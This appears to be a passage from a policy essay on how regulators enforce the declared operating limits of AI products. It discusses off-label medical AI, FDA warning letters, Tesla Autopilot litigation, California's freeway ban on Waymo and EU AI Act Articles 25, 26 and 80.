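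Off-label use is not negligence in itself. A court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this test encourages doctors to use AI to confirm ordinary care rather than to depart from it. A doctor who followed a program's unusual advice for a patient outside its label would have little evidence of having met the standard if the patient were harmed.

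The patient may also sue the maker. In 1996 the US Supreme Court refused to give makers of 510(k) devices general protection from claims under state law, but in 2008 it held that full premarket approval shields a device maker from many such claims. Most AI devices came through 510(k), so their makers can face these claims, though they can still argue that the doctor chose how to use the device.

### Why AI strains the off-label rule

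Letting doctors use products off-label assumes that they can judge whether a product will work outside its label. A doctor who gives a child an adult drug can reason from how the drug acts, lower the dose and watch the patient. A doctor using a program that reads scans usually can't see which features it relies on, and so has little basis for predicting how it will handle a child's smaller skull or unfused bones.

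Experience corrects mistakes slowly as well. Suppose a doctor uses an adult program on 50 children, 1% of whom have the disease, and the program misses half of all cases in children. The chance that even one of the 50 is a missed case is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

Most doctors in this position would see no errors and conclude that the program worked.

*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software as medical device* (Gerke, Babic, Evgeniou and Cohen, 2020) argues that the performance of medical AI depends on the people and organisation around it, so regulators should assess the whole system rather than the software alone. The organisation's role also makes off-label use harder to recognise. If a hospital sets a program to run on every incoming scan, the program processes children's scans without a doctor deciding to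 use it on any of them. Section 1006 protects a practitioner's judgement about a patient, so applying it to a default in the hospital's software is a stretch.

A hospital could have a named doctor approve each off-label setting and count the patients it affects. This would preserve the doctor's choice and give the maker and the FDA data on how the program performs outside its label. Banning off-label use of AI would be too blunt, particularly for children, because few devices have an explicit indication for them.

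### Warning letters to makers

The FDA can enforce the maker's side of the rule based on what makers publish. In a warning letter dated 10 February 2025, the agency objected to the website of Exer Labs, which makes Exer Scan, a product that analyses patients' movements (FDA, *Exer Labs, Inc*, 2025).

Exer marketed its product Exer Scan for uses beyond those covered by an exemption, rather than beyond those covered by an authorisation. The FDA lets companies sell "measuring exercise equipment", which supports rehabilitation and measures things such as range of motion, without 510(k) clearance. On its website, Exer offered to "Diagnose and Treat" muscle and skeletal disorders and to screen patients for conditions including Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The FDA considered diagnosis a new intended use, so the exemption no longer applied and Exer was selling an unauthorised device. The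 FDA asked Exer to stop distributing the product for those uses and to reply within 15 business days, and warned that it could seek seizure, an injunction or fines.

An inspection in October 2024 had also found that Exer had no procedures for controlling the product's design or handling complaints. The missing complaints procedure matters because complaints are one of the few ways a maker learns that customers use its product for something other than its declared purpose.

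According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Exer appeared to keep selling the product with much reduced claims. This is the usual aim of a warning letter, and it protects future buyers from being misled. But rewriting a website doesn't remove a function from the software, so a clinic that had bought Exer Scan to screen for Parkinson's could have kept using it that way. The off-label rule might have protected a doctor's decision to do so.

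Six months later the FDA sent a similar letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), to the maker of a mobile app. According to Covington (2025), the FDA alleged that the company had used the same exemption while marketing the app to screen for and "pre-diagnose" mobility and cognitive conditions, including Alzheimer's disease. Two cases are too few to measure how common this is, but they show that an exempt category can attract products marketed for broader uses. An assessor can check for this by comparing a company's website with its chosen category.

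### Tesla's Autopilot

The longest dispute about use outside design conditions concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's manual describes Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, as intended for use on controlled-access highways by an attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers activate it elsewhere.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing its path on a highway with ordinary junctions near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. The other five responded, but in 2020 the NTSB complained that Tesla still had not. By then a very similar fatal crash had occurred at Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the investigators that operational design domain (ODD) limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver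 decides where it is suitable. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so the matter passed to NHTSA, which can order recalls.

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it released a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to those highways.

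NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. At the same time, it opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software kept crashing. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That makes this part of the remedy least effective for the drivers most likely to misuse the system.

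### The Benavides verdict

The courts then considered a crash that happened in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

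In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It awarded $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million as Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it could not find important records of the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. Investigators who depend on the manufacturer for such records may not obtain them.

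Tesla has taken the case to a federal appeals court. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of Electrek's reporting, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief of 9 July 2026, asking the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. They also argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation.

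The effect of a three-to-one limit depends on whether it applies to Tesla's share of the victims' compensation or to the total. Tesla's 33% share is $43 million, so a limit based on that share would cut the other $200 million of the award to $129 million, reducing the whole award from $243 million to $172 million. The victims' total compensation is about $130 million, and $200 million is well under three times that.

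### Is the driver responsible?

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible throughout. Drivers receive in-car instructions to stay attentive, and they agree to do so before using the system. In the Benavides case, Tesla stressed that McGee was looking for his phone and speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. In Tesla's view, no driver-assistance system could have prevented the crash.

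Logs sometimes support this argument. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A driver who does that has taken control of the car's speed, regardless of which roads the carmaker approves for Autopilot.

The argument is weaker as a reason for having no restriction at all. A driver and a manufacturer can both be responsible for a crash, and the Miami jury put most of the blame on McGee while still holding Tesla liable. Tesla knew which roads it had designed Autosteer for, and a map can identify most of them. One software change would have applied to every driver, including those who never read the manual. A restriction could also do harm, because a map can be wrong, and a car that refuses to assist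 on a quiet country road may leave a tired driver worse off. Tesla could have made that case with crash rates by type of road, but it claimed instead that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2.

Advertising also affects how much blame a driver deserves, since people who believe a car drives itself are more likely to stop watching the road. California's case over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" ended when Tesla corrected its marketing and kept its licences in 2026, more than four years after the advertising began. The NTSB's advice, the recall, the verdict and the marketing case each dealt with part of the problem, but none required Tesla to limit Autosteer to the roads it was meant for.

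### California shrinks Waymo's envelope

California's DMV can now impose that kind of limit on driverless cars. Until April 2026, its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, and according to the California Assembly, the DMV had acted against only two companies. When cars run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV agreed to a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet rather than suspend its permit. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never got them back.

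Under the new rules, the DMV may reduce a company's fleet, operating hours or operational design domain (ODD), or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company can submit data and apply to have a restriction lifted, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied that the problem has gone.

Waymo's trouble with construction zones began before the order. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out the events.

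| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned freeway works in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations; passenger rides return later |
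| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

The November dates come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the recall report, Waymo attributed the earlier entries to software that failed to recognise the works or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy was meant to correct both faults, slow the car near suspected works and allow more help from remote staff.

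### Were the closures inside the declared domain?

The most natural reading is that they were within the declared envelope, since Waymo declared freeways without an exception for roadworks. Waymo could argue that its declaration covers roads "accessible for ride-hailing", and that a closed road is not accessible to anyone. No authority appears to have ruled on this.

That argument would not help Waymo much. If the closures were inside the ODD, the cars failed in conditions Waymo had declared them fit for. If the closures were outside it, the cars left the ODD on their own, which Waymo had certified they could not do. No passenger or operator chose to enter the roadworks, so Waymo is responsible for the failure either way.

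Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also says that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. Such an average is little help in judging the danger to a road crew, for the reason given in the first section.

Waymo went further than the order required. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, while its cars continued on city streets. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The last three are outside California's jurisdiction. The wider pause makes sense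 if the fault is in shared software, because a closure in Phoenix could cause the same failure.

The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given no timetable.

### How much proof should reopen the freeways?

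Miles driven without an incident would be a poor test, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Fifty cars passing one closure safely is therefore closer to one test than to fifty. This tendency is also why the 13 entries in April and May happened on only three dates.

The DMV should count different closures instead. By the formula used earlier for untested combinations, Waymo would need to handle 59 randomly chosen closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than 5% of closures. The selection should include night works, missing signs and knocked-over cones. Since the June remedy did not prevent the November entries, the DMV has good reason to ask for more than a description of the new software.

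When a reduced envelope excludes freeways, journeys that would have used them move to city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, or to cars with human drivers. If those alternatives are more dangerous, the ban could increase injuries overall even while it protects road crews. The DMV could reduce this risk by reopening freeways in stages, starting, for instance, with those where the road authority supplies live data on every closure.

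Still, California's method has an advantage over suspension. An authority that can only shut down a whole service will hesitate to act until something terrible happens. The DMV acted against Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident, although nobody had been hurt, and left the rest of the service running.

### Changing the purpose under the EU AI Act

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, and the original provider ceases to be the provider of that system.

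The original provider normally has to supply information and technical access, but it need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore keeps the developer's own product out of the high-risk category and limits what the developer owes to a customer who ignores the exclusion.

Article 26 applies to companies that use a high-risk system for its declared purpose. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must also make sure any input data they control suit the intended purpose. If they have reason to think even correct use presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such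 a system at work.

Article 80 concerns providers that wrongly claimed the exemption for systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to doubt the claim, it evaluates the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance within a set period. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to get round the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore avoid a fine under this article by correcting it in time.

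The procedure covers only systems that are on the high-risk list but that the provider has exempted. A developer that says its assistant is not for hiring at all has claimed no exemption, so an authority that does not believe the developer would have to rely on its general powers over products.

A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, so these articles have little effect on those uses until then.

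### An employer and a general assistant

Suppose a retail chain with a turnover of €900 million uses the office assistant described earlier, whose developer consistently excludes its use for filtering, scoring or ranking job applicants. In January 2028 the chain's personnel department starts using the assistant to score each application out of ten and rejects everyone who scores below six.

The chain has given the assistant a new purpose that is on the high-risk list, so under Article 25 the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Scoring applicants, like ranking them, is profiling, so the chain can't claim the exemption even if a manager reviews the scores.

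The chain now has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, assess its conformity, sign a declaration and register the system. It would struggle to do this honestly, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model and the developer need not hand over its documentation. In practice, the chain has to stop using the system to score applicants. If it still wants to score them, it can buy a product declared for recruitment, which would normally leave it with the lighter duties of a deployer.

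The maximum fine would be 3% of €900 million, or €27 million, since that exceeds €15 million. An actual fine would depend on things like how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and what the chain did to put it right.

If the developer's sales page had promoted hiring, as in the earlier example, the developer would be the provider and the chain would be only a deployer. An investigator should therefore save the developer's advertising as it stood when the chain bought the product, because the developer can edit a web page in minutes.

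Somebody still has to discover that the system was used outside its envelope. Rejected applicants are unlikely to know that software scored them, and the developer may not read its customers' requests. The best evidence would be the chain's own records of its requests and the assistant's answers.

An authority also needs enough records to detect discrimination. Suppose the assistant rejects 60% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. With 200 applicants in each group, the ten-point gap is about two standard errors, which is barely distinguishable from chance. With 2,000 in each group, it is more than six. If the chain keeps its records for only 30 days, the authority may have too few to show discrimination that six months of records would make obvious. But a chain that doesn't realise it has become a provider is unlikely to know that it should keep records for longer.

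### Enforcement by regime

| Regime | Who has to respect the envelope | Who is likely to notice a breach | Sanction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | The maker, in its claims; doctors may depart from the label | FDA staff who read websites; people who report injuries | Warning letter, then seizure, injunction or fines; malpractice claims against doctors | Hospitals rarely count off-label uses of AI |
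| Driver assistance (US) | The driver, who remains responsible for the car | Crash investigators, NHTSA and injured people's lawyers | Recall, damages, or action over advertising | No federal rule confines a system to the roads it was designed for |
| Automated vehicles (California) | The maker | Police, the DMV and the maker's own staff | Restriction, suspension or revocation of the permit | The required recorder covers only the 30 seconds before a collision |
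| High-risk systems (EU AI Act) | The provider, the deployer and anyone who changes the purpose | Market surveillance authorities, workers and applicants who complain | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; corrective action | Listed uses have no duties until December 2027, and a company may not know it has become a provider |
| General-purpose models | The customer, under the usage policy | The developer, through misuse monitoring | Loss of access or a claim for breach of contract | A request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and developers don't keep every customer's data |
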